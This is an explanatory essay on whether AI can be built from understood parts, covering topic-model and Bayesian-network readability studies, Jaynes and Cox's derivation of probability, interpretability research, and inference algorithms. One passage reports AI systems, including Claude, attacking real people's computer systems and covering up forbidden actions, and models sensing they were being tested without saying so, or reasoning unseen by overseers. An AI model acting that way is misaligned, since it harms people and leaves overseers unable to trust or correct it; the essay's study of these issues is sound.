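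Even a small network with familiar names can be hard to follow. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) notes that the dependencies in a Bayesian network are clear to read, but the inference is complicated and hard to interpret for users unfamiliar with probabilistic reasoning. *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) showed 20 people a network about a homicide case, along with four published methods of explaining its conclusions. Only three participants said they had basic knowledge of such networks. Eleven said the network itself gave the most insight, more than chose any of the explanations. One method presented the evidence in three levels of detail, and 13 people could not draw any conclusion from it. The study was small, and it recorded whether people felt able to reach a conclusion, not whether they had understood the network correctly.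 It suggests that a small diagram is fairly readable and that explanations of the reasoning can add to the confusion.

*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) reports a later study with a medical network, in which participants needed a median of 25 minutes and found the task demanding. The researchers left for future work any tests with domain experts or on the larger networks typical of real use, so these studies give no direct evidence about networks with thousands of variables.

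Better evidence about learned latent variables comes from topic models, which are graphical models of text. They treat each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a probability distribution over words. Nobody tells the program what the topics are. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether people could make sense of the topics. They fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, to 8,447 articles from the New York Times and 10,000 from Wikipedia. They took the five most probable words of a topic, added one word from elsewhere, and asked paid volunteers on the Internet to find the intruder. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple" at once. When a topic makes no sense to people, they can only guess.

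The model that usually predicted new documents best had the topics that people understood least. It was the only one of the three designed to represent correlations between topics. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it ranked the words that actually occurred in a new document about 852nd on average out of a vocabulary of 15,273, compared with 930th for the runner-up. But people spotted its intruders less reliably than those of the other models. Chang and colleagues note that this comparison may be flawed, because an intruder taken from a closely related topic is harder to spot. They also found signs that finer-grained topics were less useful to people. Explicit probabilities therefore do not remove the conflict between accuracy and readability that Muehlhauser described. The ranking holds for small models whose variables people have chosen and named, but a general AI was never likely to consist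 only of such models.

### Building without understanding

In 2012, a reader objected to Yudkowsky's essay in the comments on *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a LessWrong post that reopened it for discussion. "You can build things you don't understand", the reader wrote, pointing out that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands but that outperform other methods. The reader did not mind Yudkowsky having preferences about AI research, but thought he overstated his case by presenting them as certain.

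Deep learning has proved the commenter right about what works. Companies used neural networks and very large amounts of computing power to build language models that write programs and prove theorems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that a character in a video game says a line because a programmer put it there, but that generative AI is not like that at all. He also wrote that AI as a whole was further ahead than the effort to understand it. Builders therefore do not need to understand how an AI works to make it capable. One could still defend Yudkowsky's narrower point that the promoters of neural networks in 2008 had no right to be confident. Their success does not show that they had good reasons at the time, but it does count in favour of whatever reasons they had.

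The claim about safety is separate, because a very capable system can still do things its makers did not want. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Their developers had to investigate the causes afterwards. Yudkowsky expected this kind of surprise from systems nobody understands. These incidents do not show that understanding is the only remedy, since testing also exposes faults and further training can correct some of them. They also do not settle his dispute with Hanson about whether good behaviour at one level of ability is a guide to behaviour at a much higher one.

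### Explaining neural networks after training

Researchers in interpretability try to recover the understanding that the builders lacked. They study a network's activations, the numbers that its units produce while it processes an input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn these numbers into text. One language model describes a set of activations in words, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activations. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which that model's activations contained signs that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this. But training does not directly reward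 true or even readable descriptions, so the team had to check its findings by other means.

In a statement of 3 December 2026, Lindsey said that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its goals. The team used to aim at a full understanding of neural networks by dividing them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work that can help safety immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team uses activations to look for what the text leaves out, but does not consider these methods reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in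 December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic about understanding networks directly. Researchers had long been discouraged by neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Cammarata had helped find the original evidence for this and now thinks he misread it. When he retrained an old image network with modern improvements to its architecture, but with the same size and data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%.

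Cammarata also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model. The audit counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Roughly 90% of these sides had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons they studied, even by their most generous measure. The new figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses the researcher includes. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

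Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, found some support for it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. However, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

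If these results hold up, neurons in a large network may be easier to name than the topics in some graphical models, which would sometimes reverse the old ranking. A reader would still have to work out how thousands of named neurons combine to produce an answer, just as users of a Bayesian network may understand its arrows but not its inference. Yudkowsky also wanted this knowledge before anyone switched the AI on, but interpretability researchers need a trained network to study.

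## What did the essays take from Jaynes?

Yudkowsky believed that people could understand a mind before building one, partly because Jaynes had done something like this for one part of thought. Jaynes imagined a robot, listed the conditions its reasoning should meet, and showed that it would have to follow the ordinary rules of probability.

In a draft of *Probability Theory*, a book published in 2003, Jaynes (1996) traces the project to lectures he gave at Stanford in 1956. The manuscript was online for years and achieved "cult status", according to *Honesty in Inference*, a review in American Scientist.

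### The robot

Jaynes begins with a policeman who hears an alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. The policeman immediately takes him for a thief, although this does not follow by deduction. The man might be the shop's owner, coming from a costume party without his key, who is rescuing his stock after a passing truck threw a stone through the window. The policeman's confidence depends on past experience as well as on what he sees. If policemen met such scenes every night and the man always proved innocent, they would soon stop paying attention.

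Jaynes wanted to know how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. He invented the robot to avoid arguments about how human brains work, because he was interested in how one ought to reason. He recalled a 1948 talk in which the mathematician John von Neumann offered to build a machine to do anything that machines supposedly couldn't, as long as someone described the task precisely. Jaynes concluded that the only real obstacle to thinking machines was that people didn't know exactly what thinking is. Yudkowsky's essays on AI start from much the same idea.

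The robot has to meet three requirements:

1. It represents the plausibility of each statement by a real number, with larger numbers for more plausible statements.
2. Its judgments move in the same direction as common sense. If new information makes A more plausible, for example, "not A" must become less plausible.
3. It is consistent. If it can reach a conclusion in several ways, they all give the same result. It also uses all the relevant evidence it has, and it gives equal plausibilities where its knowledge is the same.

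### From the requirements to the rules

Jaynes took the main derivation from the physicist Richard Cox, who published it in 1946. Write (A|C) for the plausibility of A given C, and AB for "A and B". The robot cannot work out (AB|C) from (A|C) and (B|C) alone. A stranger may well have a blue left eye and may well have a brown right eye, but very few people have both. The robot can instead judge B first, and then judge A on the assumption that B is true. So there must be some function F for which

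(AB|C) = F[(B|C), (A|BC)]

With three statements A, B and C, and background knowledge D, there are two ways to proceed. Let x be (C|D), y be (B|CD) and z be (A|BCD). If the robot combines C with B and then adds A, it gets F(F(x,y),z). If it first combines B with A, it gets F(x,F(y,z)). Consistency requires that

F(F(x,y),z) = F(x,F(y,z))

This is the associativity equation. Averaging violates it: with x = 0.8, y = 0.4 and z = 0.2, the robot gets 0.4 one way and 0.55 the other. Multiplication gives 0.064 both ways. Taking the smaller of the two numbers also satisfies the equation, but it ignores information. If x is 0.3, the result stays at 0.3 even when y falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The derivation excludes this by assuming that F is continuous and increases whenever either of its inputs does, except where something is impossible. Every remaining solution is multiplication on some scale. In other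 words, there is an increasing function w for which

w(AB|C) = w(B|C) × w(A|BC)

If A is certain given B, then A and B together are as plausible as B alone, so certainty must have the value 1. By convention, impossibility has the value 0.

The next step concerns negation. The plausibility of "not A" should depend only on that of A, so w(not A|C) = S(w(A|C)) for some decreasing function S. The robot must also get the same value for AB whichever statement it considers first. Applied to cases where "not B" implies A, this gives

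x S(S(y)/x) = y S(S(x)/y)

where x and y now stand for the values of A and B. The solutions are S(x) = (1 − xᵐ)^(1/m), for any positive number m. The m-th powers of the values of A and "not A" therefore always add up to 1. Calling these powers probabilities, Jaynes obtains the product rule and the sum rule:

p(AB|C) = p(B|C) × p(A|BC)

p(A|C) + p(not A|C) = 1

The choice of m only changes the scale. With m = 2, the robot would store the square roots of probabilities and reach the same conclusions. Since AB and BA are the same statement, p(B|C) p(A|BC) equals p(A|C) p(B|AC), and dividing by p(B|C) gives Bayes's rule for the probability of A after learning B.

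These rules relate probabilities to one another but do not supply the starting probabilities. If the robot knows nothing that distinguishes n alternatives, the third requirement gives each a probability of 1/n. If it knows a little more, such as an average, Jaynes uses the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that fits that information.

### From a tool to a law

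Once Yudkowsky came to see the rules of probability as laws, he judged every other method by them. In his view, people might have to approximate the rules when the exact calculation required too much computing, but their results would be worse than the exact ones. *My Bayesian Enlightenment* describes how Jaynes would solve a problem in several legitimate ways and always get the same result, which Yudkowsky summed up as "Not an answer, but the answer." Jaynes would then find the faulty step in other people's solutions.

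He then applied this standard to Friendly AI. The people he argued with had plans for making an AI safe, often invented on the spot, and no two plans agreed. This reminded Yudkowsky of the rival methods of orthodox statistics. He decided that "I don't see why this would fail" expressed only the speaker's ignorance, so he demanded a design with no alternative. He began to study how probability and decision theory might extend to a mind that can examine and modify itself.

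This was a large step beyond what Jaynes had shown. Cox's theorem fixes how a reasoner should combine plausibilities once it has statements to reason about. Two robots could obey the same rules and still differ in their hardware, the statements they consider and their goals. Yudkowsky had seen a proof of uniqueness for one part of intelligence and hoped the rest would be similar.

### The claim about Bayes-structure

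In *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, Yudkowsky extended the law to minds that nobody had designed to follow it. His argument uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a lamp is equally likely to be red or green, a person's belief about its colour shares one bit with the lamp when it always matches and none when it is unrelated. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities.

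If a mind has no information about some part of its surroundings and later has ten bits, it must have met evidence in between and processed at least some of it in the right direction. Otherwise it would have created information from nothing, which Yudkowsky considered a violation of the second law of thermodynamics. Someone who knows which half of a box a molecule is in can use that knowledge to turn a little heat into work, so a mind that gained such knowledge without processing evidence could run an engine on the warmth of the air.

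The argument from mutual information shows that knowledge has to come from somewhere, which is a much weaker requirement than reasoning by Bayes's rule. A photograph shares much information with the scene in front of the camera but does not reason. A person who always believes that the lamp is the opposite colour shares one bit with it while being wrong every time. Yudkowsky's phrase "in the right direction" excludes this person, but it adds a condition that is not part of the argument.

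He also admitted that it is not very helpful to know that some form of thinking is Bayesian without knowing how. The word alone would be a password, or at best a hint at what an answer might look like. He imagined critics pointing to useful methods in their toolbox that seemed to have nothing to do with Bayes, such as regularized linear regression. In this case the hidden structure is easy to find. The method fits a line y = wx by minimizing

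Σ(y − wx)² + λw²

where the second term discourages large values of w. Now suppose that the data contain bell-shaped noise with variance σ², and that the prior for w is a bell curve around zero with variance τ². The most probable w after seeing the data is the one that minimizes the same expression with λ = σ²/τ². A number that statisticians often set by trial and error therefore has a definite meaning: it compares the noise with the expected size of the effect. Explanations of this quality would make Bayes-structure a useful idea, but each method needs its own.

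### What Jaynes thought of AI

Jaynes was scornful of AI research. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, he recalled that Peter Cheeseman's eight-page article arguing for Bayesian methods in 1988 had drawn 62 pages of replies from 26 critics. Jaynes predicted that the field would stumble about until it recognized its separation from Bayesian probability as "a disastrous error".

Jaynes's main example was the "confidence factor", a number from 0 to 100 that some programs attached to their conclusions. To combine two factors, programmers took the minimum, the product or the average, and a program called GURU offered seven rules. Jaynes replied that Cox's theorem allowed only one. He also pointed out that the programs had no way to express how likely one statement is given another. A patient who has been exercising hard is more likely to have a raised temperature than one who has been resting, so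 combining the two facts requires a confidence factor for one given the other.

Jaynes wrote about neural networks in *A Backward Look to the Future*, an essay from about 1992. He called them highly useful, more so than the rest of AI, but saw them as a false start. A network gave an estimate without indicating its accuracy. It also built its responses out of a standard S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, whereas Bayes's theorem would produce exactly the nonlinear function the problem needed.

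A small example shows what he meant. Suppose a sensor's readings follow a bell curve with variance 1, centred on 2 if a machine is faulty and on 0 if it is sound, and half of all machines are faulty. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a fault after reading x is

1 / (1 + e^−(2x − 2))

This is a sigmoid, which follows from the calculation without anyone having to choose it. Its value is 50% at x = 1 and 88% at x = 2, so it also shows how uncertain the estimate is. But the calculation works only because the distribution of readings is known for both kinds of machine. Nobody can write down the distribution of all photographs that contain a cat, and Jaynes did not explain where it would come from.

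LessWrong readers discussed this passage in 2015 and disagreed about what Jaynes was recommending. One thought he meant Bayesian networks. Another replied that he meant learning directly by Bayesian inference, and gave the example of a spam filter that starts with a huge range of hypotheses about the processes that generate email, updates all of them on every message, and averages their predictions. That seemed like far too much work. The second reading fits the essay better, because Jaynes describes Bayes's theorem there as a general rule for learning and does not mention Pearl's networks. The first reader also made a point that applies either way: much of the difficulty in machine learning is getting a model to fit the data at all, and Bayes's theorem does not provide a method for that.

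### Does the theorem prove enough?

In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern published a counterexample to Cox's theorem. He constructed a system of plausibilities over twelve possibilities that satisfies Cox's assumptions but cannot be rescaled into probabilities. The derivation needs the associativity equation to hold for all values of x, y and z, but consistency requires it only for the plausibilities that actual statements have. With few possibilities there are few statements, so the equation can fail at all the values in between without the robot contradicting itself.

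Defenders can repair Cox's theorem by assuming that the plausibilities leave no gaps. This is reasonable for Jaynes's robot, which needs one set of rules for every problem it might face. Its owner could always make the gaps smaller by adding statements about coin tosses. But Cox did not state this assumption, and needing it makes the theorem a little less inevitable than Jaynes made it sound.

The first requirement is also open to doubt. A person may feel that a probability is between 0.3 and 0.8 and that anything more exact would be made up. Some rival theories therefore use two numbers for each statement. A commenter on Bayesium, the website of the Bayesian writer Kevin Van Horn, considered this objection fatal to Jaynes's reading of Cox. Van Horn's LessWrong post *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* (2017) gave a better answer than Jaynes had, a new theorem that does not assume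 real numbers at the start. It derives probability using only the requirement that plausible reasoning preserve certain properties of ordinary logic.

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, raised a different problem in *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an essay on his website Meaningness. Cox's theorem covers propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not" but does not represent their parts. Propositional logic represents "all men are mortal", "Socrates is a man" and "Socrates is mortal" as three unrelated letters, so the third does not follow from the first two. Predicate logic can express generalizations like "all men are mortal" and relations between several objects. Chapman argued that probability theory alone cannot, because a formula like P(eaten|monster) does not specify who meets which monster, and people have to supply this from context.

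*Probability Does Extend Logic*, a reply to Chapman, treats most of this objection as a complaint about notation and the ambiguity of English, but that dismisses the objection too quickly. Van Horn, who defends Jaynes, agreed that probability does not extend predicate logic. He saw predicate logic as a tool for building the models to which people then apply probability. In a finite world, one can replace "all men are mortal" with a separate statement about each man, which suits Jaynes's policy of starting from finite sets. But describing the relation "is a parent of" among 1,000 people this way takes a million statements. The objection leaves the rules of probability intact, but it shows that an AI would also need a language for describing the world.

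Chapman had found hardly any successful applications of the alternatives to probability, and he thought that Cox was probably right for practical purposes.

### Where do the hypotheses come from?

One of Cheeseman's critics objected that Bayesian methods do not explain how to create hypotheses. Jaynes answered that no other method does either, and that this was like criticizing a computer for not pushing its own buttons. He thought people should decide which problem the robot works on.

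This answer suits a scientist who uses probability to analyse data, but an AI working on its own must find its own hypotheses. In his book, Jaynes acknowledged that a problem needs a good deal of structure before Bayesian methods apply, including a model, a set of hypotheses and prior probabilities. He added that some scientific problems never develop that much structure. Yudkowsky criticised logical AI because a person did nearly all the thinking about Socrates before the program started. His criticism therefore also applies to Jaynes's robot, which can weigh a hundred explanations of the broken window but needs someone to supply them.

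### Steinhardt's defence of other methods

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt once believed that everything should have a Bayesian explanation. He argued against this view in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), a LessWrong post that used "frequentist" for all non-Bayesian methods. A theorem often cited in favour of Bayes holds that for any non-Bayesian decision rule, some Bayesian rule does at least as well in every possible world. Steinhardt replied that the theorem does not identify the better rule, and that many Bayesian rules are terrible because their priors are terrible. He preferred a rule close to the best one overall to a perfectly coherent rule far from it.

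He also doubted that approximating Bayes is a general answer when the exact calculation takes too much computation. Suppose someone must recover a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, from a set of weighted sums. If 100 numbers out of a million are nonzero, there are about 10⁴⁴² possible sets of positions for them. A Bayesian who knows exactly how the list was generated still cannot check them all. But for random weights and enough sums, a fast method almost always finds the right list by minimizing the errors in matching the sums plus a penalty on the sizes of the numbers.

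Steinhardt's favourite example was online learning. A gambler hears advice from N people before each horse race. She trusts them equally at first, and after each race she reduces every adviser's weight according to how badly that adviser did. If losses per race lie between 0 and 1, a standard version of this method guarantees that after T races she has lost at most

√(T ln N / 2)

more than the best adviser. With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, this is about 322, or 0.03 per race. The guarantee needs no prior and no assumption about the horses. It holds even if an enemy picks the winners.

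Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Steinhardt was attacking a position he did not hold. He saw Bayes as a background theory that explains why algorithms work, and a fast algorithm that finds a good answer by Bayesian standards was no evidence against it. He would change his mind if a rule of reasoning gave wrong answers even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. He granted that neural networks had solved many problems but said this did not make them good epistemology.

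Results from online learning partly support both of them. If an adviser's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability he gave to the winner, the gambler can multiply the adviser's weight by that probability, which is Bayes's rule. Steinhardt pointed this out himself. For other kinds of loss, the best-known updates are different, and the proof of their guarantees does not use Bayesian reasoning.

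They also disagreed about safety, though neither had a worked-out solution. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that produces smiles by making people happy until it is powerful enough to fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. He doubted that any guarantee based on its past behaviour would cover this change. Steinhardt replied that a Bayesian only assigns such surprises a low prior probability, and suggested letting the AI consult its programmers at a small penalty.

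### Law, toolbox and the charge of vagueness

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018), after a Twitter conversation in which Chapman described rationality as a bag of tricks. Yudkowsky compared probability theory to geometry. Every maze with a way out has a shortest path, whether or not anyone can find it. A walker without a map may do best by keeping one hand on the wall, and could get lost by leaving it for what looks like a shortcut. But knowing that a shortest path exists may encourage her to make a map.

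This is a good answer to people who think Bayesians want one algorithm for everything, but accepting it means giving up part of the 2008 hope. If Bayes's rule is a standard for judging methods, a designer may use any method that comes close to it, including a neural network trained by gradient descent, and the rule alone gives no reason to build an AI out of Bayesian networks.

It also leaves the claim about Bayes-structure open to the objection that it is true only because it is vague. If every process that finds the truth counts as partly Bayesian, no successful AI could be a counterexample. A commenter on Steinhardt's post named an algorithm that learns causal graphs from data and said he knew of no Bayesian explanation for it and did not see what one would clarify. *Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian*, a later LessWrong post, argues that the search for such explanations has not been very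 productive, since statisticians usually make discoveries by looking for techniques that work.

In his best reply, Yudkowsky compares Bayes's rule to the Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine that no real one can surpass. An engine running between 600 and 300 kelvins can turn at most half of its heat into work, and an engineer can look for the losses that keep a real engine below this limit. Similarly, no method of updating beliefs can have a higher expected score than Bayes's rule. The comparison is precise, and it could help a designer who knows the limit. But an engineer can calculate an engine's limit from two measured temperatures, whereas the best possible belief depends on a prior, and outside simple problems nobody knows which prior to use. The comparison works best in artificial tasks where researchers choose the prior themselves, as in experiments that compare neural networks with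 exact Bayesian answers.

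## How does a Bayesian network reason, and what does it cost?

Jaynes's rules specify how a reasoner should combine probabilities, but they do not make the calculations practical. *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a chapter of the AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes how early medical programs used probability with promising results but failed to scale up because the number of probabilities they needed grew exponentially. From about 1975 to 1988, most AI researchers tried substitutes for probability. In his 1982 paper *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*, Pearl called it a myth that a respectable model of inexact reasoning had to distort or ignore the principles of probability. He used the structure of the problem to keep the calculation small, an approach he developed at length in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, the 1988 book that later impressed Yudkowsky.

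### Factorization

The rules of probability always allow a reasoner to take variables one at a time, giving each a probability that depends on all the earlier ones. A Bayesian network keeps only the parents in each of these factors:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

This is exact if each variable is independent of the other earlier ones once its parents are known. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs 2³ = 8 numbers, one for each combination of the parents' values, so the total for thirty variables is 240.

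The saving depends on how the designer draws the arrows. The textbook's example has five variables: a burglary, an earthquake, an alarm, and phone calls from two neighbours, John and Mary. With arrows from causes to effects, the network needs 10 numbers. If the designer adds the variables in a bad order, starting with the phone calls and ending with the alarm, it needs 31, as many as the full table.

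Designers can reduce the number of probabilities they need to estimate even further by assuming a pattern within each table. In a "noisy-OR", each cause produces the effect unless something blocks it, and the blocks are independent. Suppose a cold fails to cause a fever 60% of the time and flu fails 20% of the time. A patient with both then has no fever with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, so designers don't have to estimate that case separately. According to the chapter, a network for internal medicine with 448 variables needed 8,254 numbers with such patterns, compared with about 134 million for full tables.

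### The burglar alarm

*A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (Kim and Pearl, 1983) tells a story about a Mr Holmes, who gets a call from his neighbour saying that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Driving home, he hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake and remembers that an earlier one set off the alarm. He becomes less worried about a burglary, although earthquakes do not prevent burglaries.

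In the textbook's version, a burglary has probability 0.001 and an earthquake 0.002, and they are independent. The alarm can sound in four situations:

| Situation | Chance of the situation | Chance of alarm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and earthquake | 0.001 × 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.0000019 |
| Burglary only | 0.001 × 0.998 | 0.94 | 0.0009381 |
| Earthquake only | 0.999 × 0.002 | 0.29 | 0.0005794 |
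| Neither | 0.999 × 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.0009970 |

The products add up to 0.0025164, the probability of an alarm. Burglary accounts for 0.00094 of this, so once Holmes knows that the alarm is ringing, the probability of a burglary is 0.00094 / 0.0025164, or about 37%. After the news of the earthquake, only the first and third rows remain possible, so the probability of a burglary falls to 0.0000019 / 0.0005813, or about 0.3%.

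Pearl called this "explaining away". It happens only because Holmes knows about the alarm. If he had heard about the earthquake before his neighbour phoned, the probability of a burglary would have stayed at 0.1%. The change follows from the same four products, not from a rule about when to withdraw a conclusion.

### Why rules handled this badly

A logical program can apply a rule such as "if A, then B" without checking any other information, and once it has derived B, it doesn't need to keep a record of how. Neither shortcut is safe when conclusions are uncertain. Suppose a program has the rules "an earthquake suggests an alarm" and "an alarm suggests a burglary". If it chains them together, an earthquake will make a burglary more likely, when it should do the opposite.

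Researchers in nonmonotonic logic tried to repair this with exceptions, as in "an alarm suggests a burglary unless there was an earthquake". Pearl (1987), in *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning*, illustrated the problem with a boy named Joe. If Joe can read, he is probably over seven. But if the only reason to think he can read is that his father is a professor of English, we have learned nothing about his age. A programmer could add "unless his father is a professor of English" to the rule, but would then need to list every other circumstance that helps children to read early. The exception would also block a sound conclusion if someone tested Joe and found that he reads like a ten-year-old, because he is then probably over seven whatever his father does.

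Pearl's remedy for logical systems was to label each belief by its source. A program may infer a cause from an effect it has evidence for, but not from an effect it expects only because of another cause. This solves the problem of Joe's age without numbers. However, the labels cannot distinguish strong causes from weak ones. If a car won't start, finding a burned-out starter should stop a mechanic from blaming the battery, while finding old spark plugs should only make him a little less sure that the battery is at fault. Probabilities make that distinction automatically, so Pearl recommended checking any such logic against a Bayesian analysis.

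### Message passing

Adding up every combination, as in the table above, takes too long in a large network. Pearl's method breaks the calculation into messages between neighbouring variables. Suppose John phones 90% of the time when the alarm sounds and 5% of the time when it doesn't, while Mary's figures are 70% and 1%. Both have phoned, and Holmes has no other evidence.

1. John's call produces the message (0.90, 0.05), the probability of his call with and without an alarm. Mary's produces (0.70, 0.01).
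2. The program multiplies these at the alarm, which gives (0.63, 0.0005).
3. Using the alarm's table and the prior probability of an earthquake, it works out how likely both calls are with a burglary and without one. This gives the message (0.592, 0.0015).
4. It multiplies this message by the prior probabilities of burglary and no burglary, 0.001 and 0.999, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of a burglary is about 28%.

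Messages also travel from causes to effects, so the program could count the same evidence repeatedly. If the calls make an alarm more likely, and the program then treats the higher probability of an alarm as a reason to expect the calls, the evidence could appear stronger with each exchange. Pearl prevented this by excluding from each message any information that came from the variable receiving it. On a graph without loops, all the probabilities are then exact after one message has crossed each link in each direction. The 1982 version allowed each variable at most one parent, and Kim and Pearl extended it to several parents.

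The variables can update in parallel and in any order, without central control. Yudkowsky admired these properties and was careful to claim them only for networks without loops. But loops are common. For example, cloudy weather makes rain more likely and sprinkler use less likely, and both rain and sprinklers make grass wet. These links form a loop if one ignores the direction of the arrows. The messages that reach "wet grass" from its two parents both depend on the clouds, but the method treats them as independent.

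The program can keep the answer exact in two ways. It can merge rain and sprinkler into one variable with four values, which removes the loop, but merging thirty yes-or-no variables would produce one with over a billion values. Alternatively, it can solve the network once assuming the sky is cloudy and once assuming it is clear, then take a weighted average of the results. If it has to fix k yes-or-no variables to break all the loops, it must solve the network 2ᵏ times. Suermondt and Cooper showed in *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets* that even choosing the best variables to fix is computationally hard.

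Engineers also tried ignoring the loops and passing messages anyway. This worked remarkably well for turbo codes, which correct errors in transmitted data with performance close to the theoretical limit. Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (1999) asked in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* whether it also worked on other networks. In some cases the probabilities oscillated instead of settling, and simple ways of stopping the oscillation led to wrong results. There was little theory about the method at the time. Weiss and Freeman (1999) noted in *Correctness of belief propagation in Gaussian graphical models of arbitrary topology* that the main exception was graphs with a single loop.

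### Sampling

A program can also estimate probabilities by simulation. It draws values for the causes, then for their effects, and keeps only the runs that agree with the evidence. In a textbook example about rain and sprinklers, 27 of 100 runs match the observation that the sprinkler is on, and it rains in 8 of them. The estimate is 8/27, or about 30%, which is very close to the true probability. But the burglar alarm sounds in only about one run in 400, so when the evidence is that the alarm sounded, the program would discard nearly all its runs. Every further observation makes matches rarer.

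Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this waste by holding the evidence fixed and changing the other variables one at a time. With the alarm ringing, the program might start from a state with no burglary and no earthquake. It redraws "earthquake", which has a 37% probability given an alarm and no burglary. Then it redraws "burglary", using a probability of 0.3% if there is now an earthquake and 48% if there is not. It repeats these two steps many times and counts how often the current state includes a burglary. Over many repetitions, that share approaches the exact answer of 37%.

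This works because, if the program visits each state in proportion to its true probability, it moves from any state to any other exactly as often as it moves back, so the proportions stay the same. As long as it can reach every possible state, it will approach these proportions from any starting point, but it isn't guaranteed to do so quickly. Suppose two variables are each equally likely to be yes or no, but disagree only once in a million cases. A program that changes one variable at a time will need about a million steps to get from "both yes" to "both no". Anyone who stops it after a thousand steps will probably see only one of these states, with no sign that the other exists.

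### Variational approximation

Variational methods replace the true distribution with a simpler one and adjust the simpler one until it fits as closely as possible. Write x for the evidence, z for the unobserved variables and q for the simpler distribution. Then

log P(x) ≥ average over q of [log P(x, z) − log q(z)]

The gap between the two sides measures how far q is from the true distribution of z given x, so maximizing the right-hand side gives the q of the chosen kind that is closest to that distribution. This makes inference an optimization problem, and the program can stop when the right-hand side no longer increases.

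The simplest q treats all the unobserved variables as independent. For the ringing alarm, the best q of this kind gives burglary a probability of 41% and earthquake 5%, while the true figures are 37% and 23%. The earthquake estimate is far too low because explaining away makes the two causes depend on each other, which this q cannot represent. The bound is still correct, since it puts the alarm's probability at 0.20% or more and the actual value is 0.25%. Variational methods therefore guarantee a lower bound on the probability of the evidence, but they don't guarantee an accurate probability for any particular cause. A more flexible q would do better here but require more computation.

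Users of large networks must often choose between a quick answer with an unknown error and a slow one that would eventually be right. *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) reports that variational methods and message passing with loops can be accurate and much faster than sampling.

### The hardness results

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A fast method for all networks would therefore also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

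The proof turns logical puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables, such as "x or y" and "not x or z". In the network, each variable is a fair coin toss. For each condition, there is a node that is "yes" exactly when the condition holds, and a final node is "yes" when they all hold. The probability that the final node is "yes" equals the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so computing it shows whether the puzzle has a solution and how many it has.

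Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probabilities is NP-hard too. An estimate that is always off by less than 50 percentage points would be enough to solve the puzzles. We first ask for the probability that the first variable is "yes", given that all the conditions hold. If the estimate is at least 50%, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has "yes" for that variable. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below 100%, so some solution has "no". We fix the variable accordingly and repeat the process for the next one, which gives a complete solution after n questions. If the puzzle has no solution, a final check of the conditions will show this. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that random sampling does not avoid this difficulty either, unless a widely held belief about randomized algorithms is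 false.

With no evidence, 10,000 simulated runs estimate each probability with a typical error of at most half a percentage point. But when the evidence is very improbable, almost none of the runs match it, which leaves few to estimate from.

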